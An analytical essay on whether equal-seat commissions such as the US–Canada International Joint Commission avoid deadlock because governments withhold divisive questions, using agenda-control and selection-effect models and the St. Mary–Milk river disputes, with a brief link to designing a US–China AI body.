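# Hidden deadlock in equal-seat commissions: questions that governments never refer

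## Equal-seat commissions and how a question reaches them

An equal-seat commission, or parity commission, is a standing joint body in which two sides hold the same number of seats or votes, so neither can outvote the other. One example is the International Joint Commission (IJC), which helps the United States and Canada manage the lakes and rivers along their border. It has three members from each country and no neutral chair, so it can tie on any question that comes before it, but it has almost never done so in more than a century.

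Legault (2000) reported in *The Roles of Law and Diplomacy in Dispute Resolution*, a speech he gave while chairing the Canadian section of the IJC, that the Commission makes almost all its decisions by consensus. He granted that equal membership "could all too easily" produce a three-to-three split. He also quoted John Read, a Canadian judge of the World Court, who thought one could prove in the abstract that the Commission "could not possibly work" without a neutral umpire.

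His own explanation is mostly about procedure. Before the commissioners take a position, they usually appoint a board with equal numbers from each country to establish the facts, and they hold public hearings for the people affected. There may be little left to dispute by the time they decide. A less flattering explanation is that the two governments choose which questions the commissioners see and hold back the ones likely to divide them. Both explanations could be true, which makes the record hard to interpret.

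The answer matters to anyone designing a joint US–China body on AI. Equal seats would be an obvious starting point, since neither government is likely to accept being outvoted, and the IJC's record seems to support them. But if that record is free of deadlock because governments didn't refer the hard questions, a new body with equal seats could still be unable to help with the disputes that matter most.

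### Six seats and four votes

Under the 1909 *Boundary Waters Treaty*, which still governs the International Joint Commission, the US president appoints three commissioners and the Crown appoints three on the advice of the Canadian cabinet. Britain signed the treaty for Canada, which did not yet run its own foreign relations. Each country's commissioners choose their own chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Joint Commission (IJC)* (2026), American commissioners need Senate approval and each new administration appoints its own, while Canadian commissioners serve fixed terms of two to five years.

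Each of the six commissioners signs a declaration of impartiality on taking office, and under the guiding principles of the International Joint Commission is supposed to represent the Commission alone, not the government that made the appointment. A disagreement between the governments therefore need not produce a tie. If one American commissioner sides with the Canadians, that is enough for a decision.

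The treaty lets a majority of commissioners decide, which means four when all six seats are full. The International Joint Commission's *Rules of Procedure* require at least four commissioners in favour even when seats are empty. Without that rule, three of five commissioners could decide, and all three could come from one country. Requiring four means that at least one commissioner from each country must agree.

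This is why the tie is the characteristic risk of the form. On a court with nine judges, or a committee whose chair has a casting vote, disagreement produces a loser. In an equal-seat commission it can produce no decision at all, and that is the price of the promise that neither side will ever be outvoted. The drafters of 1909 saw it coming. For an even division they told "the Commissioners on each side" to report separately to their own government, wording which takes for granted that a three-three split will follow the border. (It need not. Two Americans and a Canadian could line up against two Canadians and an American, and the treaty has no separate instruction for that.)

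A tie at the IJC doesn't have to involve a vote, either. Schornack and Nevin wrote in *The International Joint Commission*, when Schornack chaired the US section, that the Commission as he had known it "never votes". Its members talk until they reach consensus. If they failed, a historian would find two national reports and no record of a vote.

### Three ways in

The treaty opens three routes to the Commission, and they differ in who can start them and in what happens on a tie.

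The first is an application for works. Under Article III, anyone who wants to divert or obstruct boundary waters (the lakes and rivers along which the border runs) needs the Commission's approval if the project would change the natural level or flow on the other side. Article IV also requires approval for dams and similar works that would raise the level on the other side, if they are in waters flowing out of boundary waters or downstream of the border on a river that crosses it. The Commission applies Article VIII, which gives each country equal and similar rights in the boundary waters and ranks conflicting uses, with drinking water and sanitation first, navigation second, and power and irrigation third. Its ruling is binding. If the commissioners divide evenly, they send separate reports and the two governments must "endeavour to agree" on a settlement. Any agreement is written into a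 protocol, which the commissioners help to carry out, but the treaty provides no further procedure if the governments fail to agree.

Under the International Joint Commission's rules, a company, city or state cannot apply to the Commission directly. It must send its application to the government on whose territory the project would stand and ask that government to forward it. In *The Great Lakes-St. Lawrence River Basin from an IJC Perspective*, Chandler and Vechsler (1992), then the legal advisers to the Commission's two sections, concluded that the government in effect controls whether an application reaches the Commission, when, and from whom. The two countries owe each other a duty to submit qualifying projects, but the Commission cannot make them do so. In 1976 it claimed the right to decide which projects need its approval, but both governments rejected the claim. The governments can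 also remove a project from the Commission's jurisdiction by special agreement, which under Article XIII includes matching legislation in the two countries.

The route most relevant to hidden disagreement is the reference under Article IX. A reference, or referral, is the formal act of putting a question to a commission. A joint reference comes from both governments and a unilateral reference from one. Article IX extends well beyond dams, to any other "questions or matters of difference" along the common frontier. The commissioners investigate and report, with any recommendations they have, within the limits set by the terms of the reference. Their report is not binding, and the treaty expressly states that it has none of the character of an arbitral award. If the commissioners split evenly, each side again reports to its own government, but here the treaty does not instruct the governments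 to negotiate afterwards.

Under the treaty, such questions "shall be referred" whenever either government requests it, and the other government's consent is not required.

Under Article X, the two countries can refer any dispute between them, not only those along the frontier, for a binding decision. Both governments must consent, and the American side also needs the Senate's consent. This is the only route with a real tie-breaker. If the commissioners divide equally or cannot reach a finding for some other reason, the question goes to an umpire, whom the parties choose by a procedure from the 1907 Hague Convention on the settlement of disputes, and the umpire's decision is final. Legault noted that in ninety years the governments had never sent the Commission anything under this article. The Government of Canada's summary, *Canada-US boundary waters treaty* (2022), still listed it as unused.

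### Referring together

What governments do under Article IX is a good deal narrower than what it allows. Either government may refer alone in theory, wrote Chandler and Vechsler, but in practice both had always given the reference. The Government of Canada describes the same habit thirty years later and adds a detail: the two governments consult on the specific terms before they send anything. Dion (2024), in *The International Joint Commission (IJC)*, a master's thesis on the Commission's structure, also finds that references have always been joint. (Dion adds that neither the treaty nor the rules specify whether one government may act alone. That is a mistake. Article IX says "either", and Rule 26 has a separate paragraph for a government that refers a question "on its own initiative".)

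The practice seems to continue. The International Joint Commission's *International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board Directive* is based on a March 2024 reference about water pollution that both governments made in partnership with the Ktunaxa Nation.

A referral rule is the rule or practice that determines whose consent a commission needs before it may take up a question. Article IX requires only one government's consent for a referral to the IJC, but by habit both governments consent. This difference matters because it shifts agenda control, the power to decide which questions a body considers. The written rule gives a government that wants to avoid a question no way to stop the other from referring it, whereas the habit lets that government decline to join the referral or hold out for terms that exclude the difficult part.

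"Veto" may be too strong a word for this, because the treaty allows either Canada or the United States to send a reference alone. But the recommendations are only advisory, and both governments usually have to act on advice about a shared river, so a report that one of them never wanted may be of little use to the other. That would be enough to sustain the habit of joint references without a legal requirement.

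### Where a dispute can stop

If the two countries disagree about something within the Commission's remit, the dispute can stop at any of four points.

1. Nobody raises it. Officials may know about the problem and judge that this is a bad year to bring it up. The International Joint Commission's *Mission and Mandates* includes alerting governments to emerging issues that could turn into disputes, so the commissioners can drop a hint. They cannot open a reference themselves.

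2. One government raises it and no reference follows. The other refuses, or the two spend years arguing over the terms. With an application for works, the host government can simply keep the papers. Non-referral is the general name for a dispute within a commission's remit that the governments never put to it, or put to it only after long delay.

3. The question gets in, but no meeting takes it up for decision. The IJC's rules leave the timing of meetings to the Commission or its chairs, subject to any direction from the two governments. The chairs of the two sections also fix the dates of hearings, and the Commission normally has to hold a final hearing before it reports on a reference. Read literally, that lets one reluctant chair hold up a report by never agreeing on a date. Delay can also be quite innocent. Schornack and Nevin count the freedom to take time among the Commission's strengths,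 because positions soften and new evidence comes in. They also concede that conditions have sometimes changed so much during a study that the question no longer mattered.

4. The commissioners try to decide and divide evenly.

Recorded deadlock is a tie, or a split along national lines, that appears in the commission's own record. Hidden deadlock is a disagreement between the two sides that stops joint action but leaves no tie in the record, because someone refused, delayed or diverted the question, or kept it from being discussed.

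Even recorded deadlock can be hard for an outsider to see. The International Joint Commission opens the minutes of its meetings to the public, but it releases a report made to a government only if that government consents, and most papers from its deliberations stay closed for twenty-five years unless the commissioners decide otherwise. A researcher could learn that two national reports exist and still be unable to read either.

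A question that never reaches a commission is not always a hidden deadlock, because governments often settle disputes without one. Moving a dispute to another channel, such as direct negotiation or a court, is diversion, and it may work well. Schornack and Nevin say that the two countries have settled many issues by exchanging diplomatic notes, and that the IJC's existence helps because the parties would rather not elevate a quarrel to it. A question is a hidden deadlock only if the disagreement was real and the other channel also failed to produce joint action. The commission's own files will rarely contain evidence of this, so it has to come mostly from other sources, such as diplomatic correspondence.

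### Why a low tie rate is ambiguous

The difficulty is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases one can see have been filtered by something related to the outcome. An invented example shows how strong it can be. Suppose two countries have 100 disputes, 30 of which would split their commissioners evenly. The governments guess well and withhold 27 of those 30, but refer everything else. The commission then receives 73 questions and ties on three, a rate of about 4 percent. A second pair of countries refers all 100 of its disputes, and its commissioners tie on four, so the recorded rate is again 4 percent. The first commission would have tied on 30 of its governments' 100 disputes and the second on only four, but nobody who reads only the two lists of decisions can tell which commission is which.

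This happens even without deliberate filtering if hard questions take longer to refer than easy ones, or if officials lose interest in asking when they expect a refusal.

One way to test these explanations is to compare the IJC with equal-seat bodies that have a forced agenda, where a calendar, an event or an outsider's complaint raises questions whether or not the members want them. If filtering explains much of why the IJC rarely ties, these bodies should tie more often, at least where the two sides are otherwise on similar terms. If they tie just as rarely, Legault's explanation, based on joint fact-finding and public hearings, looks much stronger.

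## Theory: why governments would keep a contested question out

Political scientists argued about filtered agendas in the early 1960s, in a debate over who ran American cities. Researchers usually picked some public decisions, such as those on schools or urban redevelopment, and looked at whose proposals won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method captures only one face of power. Someone who can keep an awkward question from coming up doesn't need to win a vote, and a researcher who studies only votes won't notice that person. They later called this practice "nondecision-making", in which the powerful limit public decisions to safe issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures.

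Nondecisions are hard to identify. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept never became a useful tool, partly because it covers both questions that somebody covertly suppresses and questions that a whole system tends to neglect. This criticism is fair and applies to commissions, since a dispute that no official ever raised might have been suppressed or might have mattered to nobody. A letter refusing a reference is much better evidence because it records a decision, its date and who made it.

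### What a gatekeeper gains

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model how much control of the agenda is worth to something like a school board that wants the largest budget it can get. The board proposes a single figure to the voters, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. Suppose the median voter, with half the electorate wanting less and half wanting more, would like to spend 100 and dislikes overshooting as much as falling short. If rejection means spending 80, the board can ask for 120 and just get it. If rejection means spending nothing, it can ask for almost 200. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the board can get. In Oregon the fallback started from a base tied to each school district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year, so districts could face quite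 different fallbacks because of what they had spent sixty years earlier.

In the same model, if the fallback is already at or above what the median voter wants, the board cannot get more and does best to propose no change. Anyone counting defeated budgets would find none, and might conclude that the board and the voters agreed.

In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins (2005) base a theory of the US House of Representatives on blocking. They argue that since 1890 the majority party has used its hold on nearly every stage of the legislative process to keep bills it dislikes from reaching the floor. To show how much blocking can achieve, they imagine a House in which parties have no influence over votes, and every bill that gets a vote moves policy to the median member's position. The Democrats have a majority, and their only power is to block. They block every bill that would move policy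 to the right, perhaps through a chair who won't schedule hearings or a speaker who delays. Every surviving bill moves policy to the left, so most Democrats vote for all of them, and the roll calls look like those of a disciplined party that always wins. Cox and McCubbins concede that the example overstates their theory, since some old policies are so extreme that both parties want them changed.

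They add that the more a coalition's members disagree, the more its value comes from keeping issues off the agenda. If this also holds for governments, two that agree on little should want a commission with strong vetoes and a short list of questions.

The analogy is imperfect, because in the House the people who filter the bills also vote on them. At the IJC the governments filter the questions and the commissioners decide them, so the commissioners may want to consider a question that the governments never refer. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the Commission recalled that in 2004 it had recommended a reference on invasive species in the Great Lakes. The committee endorsed the idea a year later, but the governments chose not to make the reference. This shows that the governments control which questions are referred, but it doesn't establish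 a hidden deadlock, since the two governments may have agreed that they didn't want a reference.

Counting defeats is also a poor way to detect a filter. Studies of the House usually count "rolls", measures that pass even though most of the majority party opposes them. Cox and McCubbins found tiny roll rates and took them as evidence of agenda control, but Patterson and Schwartz (*Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, 2020) calculated that chance alone would produce roughly the same rates. Rolls are common elsewhere. Shor and Kistner estimate that they make up about 1 in 20 floor votes in Texas, where one party has held both chambers for more than two decades.

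If six commissioners each voted by tossing a coin, there would be 64 equally likely patterns of votes. Twenty of them are three-three ties, or 31 percent, but only two are splits along national lines, or 3 percent. So a low rate of national splits is unremarkable by itself. Schornack and Nevin count two in more than 118 matters, where coin-tossing would have given three or four. The near-absence of ties of any kind does need explaining, because coin-tossing would be unlikely to produce it.

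### What courts and treaties have in common with commissions

Lawyers met the selection problem in court statistics. Many disputes settle, and Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the ones that go to trial are neither a random nor a representative sample of the rest. The model, as Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set it out, has each side estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. A trial follows only if

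P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where P_p is the plaintiff's estimate, P_d the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages at stake. If a trial would cost them 30 more than a settlement and 100 is at stake, their estimates have to differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Close cases pass that test more easily. In Klerman and Lee's example, the two sides read the facts one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff's reading puts the case right on the legal line, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16 percent, a gap of 34 points. If both readings put the case far on the defendant's side, the same difference in readings produces estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent, and the parties settle because they agree about who would win.

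The evidence mostly supports the claim that cases that go to trial are unusual. Klerman and Lee report a study in which experts read medical malpractice files. Of the claims that involved a real error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that involved no error. In some thirteenth-century prosecutions, judges began taking jury verdicts even where the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendants guilty in 37 percent of the settled cases and 82 percent of the others. But an analysis of New York lawyers' confidential closing statements found that settlements and expected trial awards were almost identical. This suggests little or no selection, so the size of the effect has to be measured in each setting.

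A plaintiff can sue alone, so disagreement brings a case to trial. A commission that depends on joint references receives a question only if both governments agree to refer it, so disagreement should keep the question out. Judging from a court's docket would therefore overstate how contested ordinary disputes are, while judging from a jointly referred docket would understate it.

The record is still of some use. Priest and Klein thought selection was so strong that researchers could learn nothing from trial outcomes about the law behind them. Klerman and Lee disagree, arguing that comparisons between decision-makers or over time are still informative in many plausible settings. Comparisons of tie rates should be informative too, if the filter is much the same in the bodies or periods being compared.

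Treaties raise a problem closer to the commission's. By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states comply with most of their treaties despite very little enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They describe a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about as few wrong notes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras in her district switched to easier music.

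Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, agree on a cut, and suspend the deal if one of them cheats. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent suspension can protect a cut of only about 37 percent. Countries unwilling to punish each other will therefore sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

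Some arms control fits this well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze intercontinental missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and the second round's treaty allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Terms like these are easy to comply with. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer" for why, though they suspect that the change in the Soviet Union was a large part of the reason. They also grant that showing how a statistic could mislead is far from showing that it does. Anyone who suspects that the IJC's record is misleading would likewise need evidence that it is.

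### Two governments and one river

Suppose an upstream state wants to build a dam from which it would gain 10 and the downstream state would lose 6. Nothing stops it from building, so the dam is the status quo. The two governments could instead refer the matter to a commission, whose report would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the dam and leaving both at zero. Each government consents only if it expects more from the commission than from the status quo.

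Upstream refuses a reference because it expects 5 with one and 10 without, while downstream asks for one because it expects −3 instead of −6. Better odds wouldn't change upstream's mind, because any chance of stopping the dam leaves it worse off than no reference at all. Fairer commissioners wouldn't either, since upstream may think very highly of them and still prefer to keep what it has.

If everything else stays the same but the works need the commission's approval, as many do under Articles III and IV of the Boundary Waters Treaty, the default becomes no dam. Upstream expects 5 from applying instead of 0, so it applies. Downstream expects −3 instead of 0 and would keep the matter away from the commission if it could. The power to block is most valuable to whichever side the default favours, which is Romer and Rosenthal's point about fallbacks in another setting. A single tie rate for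 both applications and references therefore mixes cases that were filtered in two different ways.

The example so far assumes that the commission always reaches a decision. Suppose instead that its members have a 60 percent chance of tying, that a tie leaves the dam in place, and that either side is equally likely to win when they do decide. The chance of stopping the dam falls to 20 percent, and the downstream government's expected gain from asking falls from 3 to 1.2. If preparing the case and pressing a reluctant neighbour would cost it 2, it doesn't ask. The disputes most likely to split the commissioners can therefore also go unreferred because the complaining government never asks, which leaves no refusal for a historian to find.

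Both governments will consent in some circumstances, most easily when they share a loss. If each country loses 8 from a polluted lake, and a study costing each of them 1 has an even chance of ending the loss, each expects −5 with the study and −8 without it.

Uncertain facts can have the same effect. Suppose upstream's dam might flood upstream's own towns, so it is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to upstream, and finding out requires data from both sides of the border. If upstream builds without a study, it expects +1. If a joint study would expose a bad dam, and a good one would survive the commission half the time, upstream expects 2.5 from referring. Downstream expects −1.5 instead of −6, so both agree to refer. But if upstream learns privately that its dam is good, it expects 5 from referring and 10 from building, so it no longer agrees. Consent is therefore easiest to get early,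 before either side knows what it stands to lose.

Reciprocal interests do not always lead governments to refer a dispute. Schornack and Nevin point out that some border rivers flow north and others south, so each country is upstream somewhere, and they regard this as a strong incentive to agree. Suppose a second river has the same dispute with the roles reversed. If the governments refer neither dam, each gains 10 from its own and loses 6 to its neighbour's, which leaves it with 4. If they refer both, each expects 5 − 3 = 2, so they would rather build and put up with each other's dams. Reciprocity does produce consent if the harm outweighs the gain. With a harm of 14, referring both dams improves each side's position from −4 to −2. Reciprocity also works if the commission can offer something better than a yes or no. A redesign that leaves the builder with 8 and costs the neighbour 1 would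 give each country 7 across the two rivers.

Downstream could still use its legal right to refer the question alone, for an expected gain of 3, but a one-sided reference is weaker than a joint one. The Commission's studies depend on outside help. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 20 expert boards and task forces drawing on around 300 people from various organizations. An unwilling government could withhold its experts and data, or ignore the report, which is only advisory. If the chance of stopping the dam fell to one in six, downstream's expected gain would shrink to 1. The right would then not be worth using if upstream would retaliate in another dispute and cause downstream a loss of more than 1. Downs and colleagues quote the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes on similar caution among treaty partners, who may later need the support of a violator they punish today.

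A government's right to refer a question alone can work as a threat even if it is never used. Upstream expects about 8.3 if downstream makes a one-sided reference. It can expect 9 if it instead joins a reference with terms narrow enough to reduce the risk to its dam to one in ten. Downstream gains 0.6 from the narrow reference and avoids retaliation, so it accepts if it would have lost more than 0.4 to retaliation. The two governments then jointly refer the question without its hardest part, and the commissioners may well agree on what remains.

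### One hundred disputes

Under the model, severe disputes should reach the commission less often than mild ones. To see how this affects the tie rate, suppose two countries have 100 disputes, 70 mild and 30 severe. They refer 90 percent of the mild ones, and the commissioners tie on 1 percent of those. They refer 10 percent of the severe ones, and the commissioners tie on 60 percent of those.

| | Disputes | Referred | Expected ties on record | Expected ties if all were referred |
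|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Severe | 30 | 3 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 2.43 | 18.7 |

The recorded rate is 2.43 out of 66, or about 3.7 percent. Had the governments referred everything, it would have been 18.7 percent.

A commission that received every dispute could have the same tie rate. If the governments referred all 100 disputes and the commissioners tied on only 10 percent of the severe ones, they would tie 0.7 times on the mild disputes and 3 times on the severe ones, which is again 3.7 percent. But severe disputes would make up 30 percent of this unfiltered docket and less than 5 percent of the filtered one, so a researcher who could grade disputes by difficulty would learn more about the filtering than one who only counted ties.

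The filtered rate also depends on very few cases. It would fall to about 1 percent if none of the three severe disputes referred ended in a tie, and rise to 5.5 percent if all three did. If governments referred half of the severe disputes instead of a tenth, the expected rate would be about 12 percent.

The calculation makes the questionable assumption that the 27 severe disputes that stayed out would have had the same 60 percent tie rate as the three that got in. If governments let in the more tractable disputes, the true rate for the rest is higher. If they turn to the commission only in desperation, it could be lower. Diversion may also have settled some of the disputes that stayed out, so the 16 or so missing ties are not necessarily all hidden deadlocks.

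### Other reasons for a quiet record

The commissioners may really be impartial, as they promise to be. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that the tie rate should depend on who holds the seats. If impartiality is the main reason ties are rare, they should appear when a government appoints loyalists and fade when it stops, even if the questions stay the same. There should also be signs of individual commissioners siding with the other country on severe questions.

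Joint fact-finding was part of Legault's explanation, and Schornack and Nevin favour it too. They stress that the study teams are independent, so the commissioners argue from one set of findings instead of two. If that's right, commissioners should disagree at first and converge as the results come in. Ties should cluster on questions that facts can't settle, such as how to share a river too small for both countries. Schornack and Nevin remark that abundance is much easier to manage than scarcity. An equal-seat body without joint studies should tie more often on similar questions, which complicates the forced-agenda test. A body that has to answer by a deadline may have had no time for a study. If it ties often, the cause could be the lack of a study rather than the lack of a filter, so a fair comparison needs forced-agenda bodies that also have shared facts.

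Severe disputes may also be missing from the docket because the governments foresaw roughly what the commission would recommend and settled without a reference. Settlement in anticipation is the hardest rival explanation to tell apart from withholding, because both keep severe disputes off the docket. If governments settled in anticipation, there should be an agreement, probably soon after somebody proposed a reference, on terms like those the commission would have suggested, whereas a withheld dispute should continue while the side favoured by the default keeps its advantage.

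The river model gives some reason to doubt how much anticipation of a reference can achieve. If downstream's only threat is a one-sided reference with a one-in-six chance of success, upstream would pay up to about 1.7 to avoid it, and downstream would accept anything above 1, or less if it fears retaliation. The two could strike a bargain, but the payment would be small compared with the dam's damage of 6. Generous settlements before any reference would therefore be evidence that the commission has more influence than in the model, or that the governments had other reasons to be generous.

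Finally, there may have been few real disputes. The two countries are rich, friendly and bound together by trade. Schornack and Nevin report only one application since 1990 for a project likely to affect levels and flows across the border, and they attribute this to how developed the region already is. They also ask how anyone would measure "disputes that never happened". Records from outside the commission can partly answer that question. If disputes were rare, diplomatic files, legislative debates and local newspapers should contain nearly as few as the docket, and tied votes should be scarce even on a forced agenda, at least until a drought or a new mine creates a dispute. If governments were withholding questions, the files should contain complaints, requests and refusals that have no counterpart in the commission's own papers.

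## Counts of decisions: what the International Joint Commission's record shows and omits

Between 1909 and the mid-2000s, the IJC's commissioners split along national lines twice. Schornack and Nevin compare those two splits with more than 118 dockets, the Commission's numbered case files, which they divide into 61 applications for works and 57 references. The two splits amount to 1.7 percent of 118 dockets.

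A docket counts as an agreement if at least four of the six commissioners signed the decision, even if the other two dissented. Schornack and Nevin mention occasional minority reports before their time. The figure also leaves out what the governments did next, so neither of the following cases counts as a split. In 1920, at the governments' request, the Commission drafted a treaty that would have put it in charge of sewage treatment on both sides of the border, but the governments never signed it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two governments also did not implement the 1962 recommendations on the Pembina River.

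### The total in 2026

The IJC's public list of cases, *Dockets*, had 126 entries when the newest was a 2017 reference on the Souris River. The March 2024 reference on the Elk and Kootenai rivers, apparently the latest, brings the total to 127, although the IJC numbers it *125R*. Two splits are 1.6 percent of either total.

Only seven of these files are newer than the one Schornack and Nevin called their latest, and all seven are references. Most are requests for studies or coordination, on subjects such as flood maps for the Richelieu River and phosphorus in Missisquoi Bay. The list doesn't include outcomes, so it can't rule out a third split. The two most recent files couldn't have added much by 2026. The Souris file, the IJC's *123R*, was still marked as in progress, and Houle, in *Read about the IJC's Recent Activities in Our 2025 Annual Report*, reported progress on the Elk–Kootenai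 study, not its completion.

Many dockets were unlikely to divide the commissioners. Docket *114R* is a reference on how to run local watershed boards, which the Commission itself had recommended. The mining company Cominco applied twice to store two feet of water in Kootenay Lake, once for a single winter. Other applicants wanted to replace old timber dams. A tie rate that includes these dockets is a poor measure of how often the Commission deadlocks on contentious questions.

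The sources also differ on how many applications the Commission approved. Schornack and Nevin report that it approved 49 of the 61. In six cases it took no action or deferred a decision, usually at the applicant's request, and in the other six the applicant withdrew or the Commission dismissed the application on technical grounds. The Congressional Research Service cites an account in which the Commission approved 60 of 61 applications between 1909 and 1995, and adds one approval since then. That later approval can't explain the gap of eleven, and neither source mentions the other's figure.

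The difference matters for hidden deadlock. If the Commission approved 60 applications, nearly every one it received succeeded, but if it approved 49, about a fifth ended with neither an approval nor a tie. An applicant who heard that the commissioners were divided could ask for a deferral, and the file would then record the request but not the disagreement. Schornack and Nevin don't say whether that ever happened.

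### Two splits over the same scarce water

Both splits came from the dry region where Montana meets Alberta and Saskatchewan. The St. Mary and Milk rivers both rise in Montana and flow into Alberta, but the Milk then turns back into Montana. Farmers on both sides of the border want the water for irrigation, and water consumed by crops on one side is unavailable to the other.

The Boundary Waters Treaty required Canada and the United States to treat the St. Mary and Milk rivers as one stream and share the water equally. It also gave Canada first claim to 500 cubic feet per second of the St. Mary during the irrigation season, and gave the United States the same claim on the Milk. Timothy Heinmiller describes the dispute that followed in a chapter of *The First Century of the International Joint Commission* (2020), edited by Macfarlane and Clamen. Canada wanted to divide everything above the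 first claim equally. The United States wanted the next 500 cubic feet per second of each river to go to the country without the first claim, and only the rest to be divided equally. They also disagreed about where to measure the rivers, and the US government said it would ignore any ruling that went against its reading of the treaty. After hearings that ran from 1915 to 1921, the commissioners compromised by accepting the American position on where to measure and the Canadian position on how to divide.

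The United States soon wanted to change the result. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg gave the figures in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Canada (Phillips)*. When the St. Mary carried 1,000 cubic feet per second, Canada received 667 and the United States 333, whereas the American proposal would have given each country 500. The existing rule favoured the United States on the Milk, but by Heinmiller's figures the Milk's median flow is only about a fifth of the St. Mary's.

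Kellogg sent the request directly to the chair of the Commission's American section. He reasoned that a joint reference "was not necessary" because the Commission had taken up the 1921 order on its own initiative. Canada did not want the question reconsidered, and the U.S. State Department filed the later correspondence under the Canadian government's "disinclination" to consent. In 1932 the American commissioners voted to reopen the order and the Canadian commissioners voted against it, so the order stood.

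A question that one government opposed reached the Commission without the usual joint consent, and the commissioners tied on it, as one would expect if joint consent normally keeps divisive questions out. This is only one case, though, and the same commission had agreed on the same rivers in 1921. The tie was also over whether to consider the question at all. The Canadian commissioners controlled the agenda from inside the Commission by voting against reopening, so the merits of the American proposal never came to a vote.

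The second split is harder to reconcile with a strict filter, because it shows that the governments do sometimes refer a question that divides the commissioners. In the late 1940s Canada began irrigation works that would use most of the water in the Waterton and Belly rivers, just west of the St. Mary. The United States objected that it might later want to divert those rivers itself, and asked for extra St. Mary water as compensation. Canada refused, and the governments referred the dispute to the Commission in 1948. According to the IJC's *57R*, the Commission "divided on national lines" after two years of investigations and hearings, and each section reported separately to its own government. Canada went ahead with its irrigation works, and Heinmiller thinks only the terrain kept the dispute from escalating further, because it made American retaliation prohibitively difficult.

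Heinmiller says this was the only time the commissioners filed separate reports, while Schornack and Nevin say they did so in both disputes. If Heinmiller is right, a researcher who searched the archive for separate reports would find only one of the two splits along national lines.

None of the 61 applications produced a split. One of the two splits came from among the 57 references, and the other arose from the 1921 order, which belongs to a file, the IJC's *9S*, that is neither an application nor a reference.

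A case can fail without adding to the count, as one did at nearby Sage Creek. A Montana rancher complained that people in Alberta were taking water that normally flowed across the border. According to the IJC's *53R*, the Commission "was unable to find a mutually satisfactory solution". Heinmiller instead writes that the Commission recommended dividing the water and building a dam, and that both governments rejected the plan as too expensive. The case looks like a hidden deadlock if the IJC's summary is right, but if Heinmiller is right, the governments agreed with each other and disagreed with the Commission.

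Montana tried again in 2003–4, when its governor asked the Commission to reopen the 1921 order. The Commission held public meetings and appointed a task force, which recommended changes in how officials administer the order. The order did not change, and there was no tied vote to record. In the summer of 2026, the IJC invited comments on another set of recommendations for sharing the two rivers (*Public Comment Period on the International St. Mary and Milk Rivers Study*, 2026).

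### A tie-breaker that needs both governments' consent

The Commission's remedy for ties is the umpire under Article X, which the Canadian government still listed as unused in 2022. It may have gone unused because both governments must consent before the umpire can act. In the earlier river example, a commission that ties 60 percent of the time has a 20 percent chance of stopping the dam, so upstream expects 8 from a reference and 10 without one. If an umpire breaks ties with even odds, the chance of stopping the dam rises to 50 percent and upstream expects only 5 from a reference, so it has even less reason to agree to one.

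The umpire would be most useful in the disputes where the commissioners are most likely to tie, but the side favoured by the status quo also has the most reason to refuse to refer those disputes. Unless the stalemate is hurting both governments, or neither can guess who would win, the treaty's tie-breaking provision can go unused for a century.

The governments aren't opposed to binding decisions in general. Schornack and Nevin note that the governments have sometimes bypassed the Commission and signed treaties creating other arbitral bodies. They may have left Article X unused because they prefer a tribunal designed for a single dispute, with its own members and a narrow question, or because advice and negotiation were enough.

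### Selection or good procedure

In their conclusion to the collection, Macfarlane and Clamen argue that the two countries tend not to send a matter to the Commission unless they expect a result that both can accept. The countries are unlikely to agree to refer a matter that looks likely to split along national lines, and this can "skew the so-called success rate". One of the two editors worked on the Commission's staff for more than three decades, so the claim deserves some weight. But the editors present the chapter's arguments as personal opinion, and they don't count the questions that the governments never referred.

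They also list reasons for staying away that have little to do with an expected split. A study may cost too much, the timing may be bad, or the governments may lack confidence in the current commissioners. Sometimes a province or state objects even though both national governments are willing. British Columbia tends to be wary of the Commission, while Ontario and New York are more likely to seek its help. Even in the decades when the Commission was most prominent, the governments reached agreements outside it on questions as large as the St. Lawrence Seaway, Niagara Falls and the Columbia River.

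Schornack and Nevin credit the Commission's procedures instead. Before a study begins, its expert members agree on what to measure, how, and for how long. Most work for their own governments but serve in a personal capacity, so they can be independent while still knowing which recommendations their governments would carry out. They meet in "drab conference rooms", away from the press, which makes it easier for them to change their minds. The commissioners try "at all costs" to avoid a split decision.

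The 1921 order is good evidence for this view. The commissioners faced a zero-sum question and an American threat to ignore the answer, but they agreed after six years of hearings. The officials who have administered the division since then also keep small disputes from growing. They check each country's share roughly every two weeks, and a country that has taken too much normally makes up the difference in the next period. Disagreements settled this way never become dockets, even though neither government has withheld them from the Commission.

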